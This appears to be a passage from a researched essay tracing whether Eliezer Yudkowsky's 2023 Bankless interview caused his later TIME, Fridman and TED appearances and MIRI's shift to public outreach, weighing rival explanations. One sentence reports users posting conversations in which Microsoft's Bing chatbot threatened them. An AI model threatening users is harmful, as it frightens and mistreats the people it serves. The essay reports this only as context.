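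Yudkowsky answered that stopping AI would take states and international agreements, and that all such agreements tend ultimately to be backed by force. He said he had not proposed that individuals use violence, and that the "killer argument" against it was that it would not work. His claim about agreements is too broad, since countries keep many trade and climate treaties for the benefits and goodwill, without any threat of attack. He needs only the narrower claim that an AI ban would require force, because he thinks a single country that ignored it could kill everyone.

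In the talk, he said he had more or less founded the field of alignment, and added, "I consider myself to have failed." His "wild guess" was that an AI smarter than humanity would arrive after zero to two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer, the design behind current language models. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he repeated that a six-month moratorium could not close the gap. He said he had no realistic plan to offer when people asked what he wanted.

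A TEDx group, one of the local organizations that hold events under TED's name, accidentally posted the recording early on its channel. On 7 May, bayesed (2023) shared it on LessWrong in *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky tweeted that it looked like his "Sudden Unexpected TED Talk" had got out. In the comments on the post, one admirer called him a poor speaker who was turning people against the cause. Another pointed to the standing ovation and thought his lack of polish made him look sincere. A third asked why the organizers had invited him, and in such haste, which still has not been publicly explained.

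### Verdict on each link

None of the links from the Bankless interview to TIME, Fridman and TED is documented. The link to TIME is plausible but weak. Yudkowsky had heard Adams ask about stopping AI, but he credited his friends, and the open letter accounts for the timing. The link to Fridman is plausible and somewhat stronger, because the Bankless interview was Yudkowsky's most prominent recent appearance when Fridman announced his plan, but Fridman never named it as a reason. The link to TED is unsupported. If an earlier appearance led to that invitation, it was most likely the TIME article, and Bankless could have contributed only indirectly, by helping to bring about the article or the Fridman interview.

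## Other explanations for the 2023 media wave

Yudkowsky did at least fifteen interviews, talks and articles between February and July 2023, counting only those MIRI chose to list. After his TED talk, he appeared on EconTalk, the Fox News Rundown and Logan Bartlett's show in May. By the end of July he had also spoken to Bloomberg, The Spectator, the broadcaster David Pakman and Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman with a podcast. If the Bankless interview didn't prompt these appearances, something else must explain why so many people wanted to hear from him and why he agreed.

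### Time for podcasts

Yudkowsky agreed to the interview partly because he had time. He told Bankless that he was on something of a sabbatical, "which is why I have time for podcasts", and that he hadn't decided what to do afterwards. He might join an AI company such as Anthropic, join a small research group such as Redwood Research, or "just write" and go on explaining why the problem was hard. He was therefore already considering more public work before anyone had heard the episode. He also said that AI had advanced far enough for him to speak his mind without baffling people, which would have been true with any interviewer.

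Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI had also become less cautious about discussing how powerful AI could get. In a comment on MIRI's October 2023 announcement of its new leadership, a staff member recalled the long-prevailing view there that such talk would only excite people into building AI faster. By then, many at MIRI thought the balance of risks and benefits had changed.

Yudkowsky's free time and the public's new interest in AI could have led to both the Bankless interview and the appearances that followed. In that case, the interview would look like the cause of the later appearances only because it came first. It could have come first because a podcast can book a guest and release the conversation within weeks, while TED holds its main conference once a year and magazines usually want an opinion article to be tied to a news event.

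The interview's effect can't be tested directly, but the two explanations predict different things. If the Bankless interview led to the later appearances, someone who booked Yudkowsky afterwards would probably have mentioned it, and nobody is known to have done so. If interest in AI risk was rising generally, other people with similar warnings should have found an audience at about the same time, and they did. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, spoke out about the danger that year. In May, they and leaders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. General interest therefore explains more than the interview does, though the interview could still have helped Yudkowsky get some of his later appearances.

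### ChatGPT, Bing, GPT-4 and the open letter

ChatGPT is the factor most likely to have contributed to the whole series of appearances. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) credits it with having "sparked much of the post-2022 conversation about AI risk". It clearly affected the Bankless interview, where Adams's first question was about it.

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February, two weeks before the interview came out, and some users soon posted conversations in which it threatened them. Yudkowsky joked in the question session that Bing "already has its partisans". He also mentioned getting language models to "at least not threaten your users with death" as an example of the crude experiments researchers could already run. He didn't think this was the same problem as alignment, but Bing's threats gave people who had never read about AI risk a visible example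 of a chatbot doing things its makers didn't want.

GPT-4 and the open letter came out after the Bankless interview, so they can explain only what followed it. The letter explains the TIME article but not Fridman's plan to interview Yudkowsky, which came slightly before the letter. GPT-4 might explain that plan, since Fridman announced it while talking to Altman about the new model.

The gap after the Bankless interview also fits this explanation. MIRI lists no appearances by Yudkowsky between the interview and the TIME article more than five weeks later. If the interview had prompted many invitations, one might expect him to have appeared on a few other podcasts in that time. But MIRI lists only appearances it considers noteworthy, so small shows could be missing, and some invitations from those weeks may have led to interviews in April or May.

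The staff member who recalled MIRI's old caution also attributed the public's change of mood partly to GPT-4, because ordinary people could now try it for themselves and the subject no longer felt like distant science fiction. Through seven months of media appearances and polling, MIRI had learned that the general public was much more receptive to its arguments than people in tech, who had tended not to be persuaded.

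In its short summary of the period, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* mentions draft bills, the touring "godfathers" of AI, and the letter, which it says more than 30,000 experts signed. It does not mention Bankless. The omission means little in so short a summary, but it is what one would expect if the podcast had been a small part of the year's events.

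### The reputation he already had

These events explain why journalists and podcasters wanted somebody to talk about AI in 2023, but not why they chose Yudkowsky. He had been on Sam Harris's podcast five years earlier, and The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* traces his prominence to warnings he gave long before the latest AI boom. Another sign of his prominence is that, as he mentioned on Bankless, somebody had found that an earlier language model sounded smarter if the user first told it that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky.

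In 2022 Yudkowsky had also become known for despair. On 1 April, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He published *AGI Ruin* two months later. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky's later book, opens with the April post.

The Bankless hosts knew some of this material. They linked to Yudkowsky's 2017 reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, and Adams began the question session with a line he attributed to MIRI's executive director, "We've given up hope, but not the fight." If two cryptocurrency podcasters could find Yudkowsky through his earlier work, so could Fridman, who interviewed AI researchers regularly, or the organizers of TED's session on AI.

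Yudkowsky's reputation explains why people thought of him once they wanted a pessimist, but not why the appearances came when they did. He had been well known in AI circles for years without a run of appearances like this one.

### MIRI's differing accounts

MIRI's staff have described the start of the wave in several ways. In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) wrote that Yudkowsky "kicked off our new wave of public outreach" with the TIME article and "a follow-up TED Talk", and that both appeared to have had a big impact. He then mentioned podcasts that Yudkowsky and Soares had done "since then" and called the Logan Bartlett interview the best on substance. He listed Bankless further down, among other "unusually-good" appearances and articles.

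Read literally, Stewart's account puts the Bankless interview after the TIME article, which is wrong. He had only recently joined MIRI and was summarizing almost two years of news. But the account makes sense if "outreach" means work that MIRI planned. Gretta Duleba helped edit the draft of the TIME article before she joined MIRI and became its communications manager. She has since said she is comfortable calling the wording of the passage on air strikes a mistake. The Bankless interview, by contrast, was unrehearsed, and Yudkowsky called it an experiment.

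Yudkowsky still doubted the value of educating the public when he gave the Bankless interview, which suggests that it was not an early result of a new policy at MIRI. MIRI's media page correctly puts the interview before TIME, but it describes all its entries as coming after a "strategy pivot in early 2023".

The account most favorable to Bankless is MIRI's January 2024 strategy update. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, wrote that the public and policymakers had been more open to arguments about extinction than MIRI expected. His first examples were the reception of "Eliezer's February interview on Bankless" and of the TIME article. He gave this openness as one reason for MIRI's turn to public communication.

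So the media page describes the interview as a result of the new strategy, while Bourgon's update describes it as a reason for the strategy. Both can be partly right if the strategy changed gradually, as it seems to have. MIRI began trying out Bourgon as its leader in February 2023, made his appointment official in June and announced it in October. "Early 2023" looks like a date chosen afterwards for a change that took most of the year.

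None of these accounts describes the Bankless interview as leading to TIME, Fridman or TED. Bourgon treated the interview and the TIME article as two examples of the same surprise. But his update shows that people at MIRI noticed how listeners reacted, which makes it a little more likely that the reaction was among the things Yudkowsky's friends told him about before he wrote for TIME.

### Audience figures and a question at the White House

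A saved copy of the interview's YouTube page (Bankless, 2023) shows 294,537 views. The copy is undated, so it doesn't show how many people had watched by the end of March, when the number might have influenced an editor or another host. The count also leaves out everyone who listened in a podcast app or read the transcript, which LessWrong users posted because the episode had "gotten a lot of traction".

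Fridman almost certainly reached more people, since his show had a much larger following. A proper comparison would need view counts taken on the same day for the Bankless, Fridman and TED recordings, because all three have kept gaining views. The TED total would also have to include views of the copy a TEDx group posted early.

Even exact figures wouldn't show who influenced whom. Someone who discovered Yudkowsky through the TIME article in March could have watched the Bankless interview in April, and that view would count towards the podcast's apparent reach even though it resulted from the article. A total also doesn't show who was watching, and one TED organizer would have mattered more to the later invitations than 100,000 other viewers. Some of the people behind the 294,537 views must have stopped watching early, as the interview runs for more than an hour and three quarters.

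The best figure for the TIME article comes from MIRI, Yudkowsky's own organization, and not from TIME. MIRI said the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week, but did not give a number of readers. Because this ranking covers a particular week, it is better evidence of immediate attention than an undated YouTube total.

The article also reached the White House. *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records a briefing on 30 March, the day after TIME published the article. A reporter began with the open letter, saying that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI. Jean-Pierre pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the previous October, and said that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

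The reporter then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", a phrase from the TIME article. He asked, to laughter, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies the reporter as its correspondent Peter Doocy and the expert as Yudkowsky. Doocy added that the claim sounded crazy and asked whether it was. Jean-Pierre replied that there was a process in place, and later thanked him for the drama.

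Stewart described this as "concerned questioning", which overstates the concern, given how much everyone laughed. Jean-Pierre never said whether the administration thought extinction was a real risk, so the exchange isn't evidence that the article changed policy. But its link to the article is documented, because within a day somebody repeated Yudkowsky's words in public and a news report named him as the source. No similar record links the Bankless interview to any of his later appearances.

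### MIRI's new strategy, the book and 2026

The clearest lasting effect of the media wave was on MIRI. For most of its history, MIRI had concentrated on research and on reaching technical people who might do more of it. In the January 2024 update, Bourgon said MIRI would push for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, explain the danger to a broad audience, and continue some research, which he expected to get the lowest priority.

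MIRI had reasons to change its plans before the Bankless interview. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research program it began in 2017 had "largely failed", and the organization spent the next two years looking for a better plan. Bourgon gave two main reasons for the new plan: MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and its attempts at communication had gone moderately well. The Bankless interview can have contributed only to the second reason, alongside the TIME article. Bourgon also cited the unexpected abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the public statements by Hinton and Bengio, and the one-sentence statement on extinction.

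Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, disagreed. She argued in a footnote that MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term was in research. She thought that technical evidence aimed at government advisers and AI companies would do more good than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, followed in September 2025, as MIRI (2025) announced. A year later, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an anniversary post subtitled "One Year Closer", called it an "instant bestseller" and listed admirers as far apart as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. (So8res is Soares's username on LessWrong.)

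By then Yudkowsky was speaking to lawmakers. According to MIRI (2026), he and Soares joined other researchers to brief Senator Bernie Sanders on superintelligence, and a two-minute clip of the meeting went viral. Yudkowsky and Soares discussed the book on the BBC and ABC, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a congressional hearing in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Yudkowsky also delivers some of the darkest moments in the documentary *The AI Doc*, in which he advises people not to have more children.

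Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares is known to have traced the book, the briefing or the film to Bankless. The only documented connection is indirect, through Bourgon's update. If the reception of the interview helped persuade MIRI that the public would listen, it contributed a little to the later communications work, including the book.
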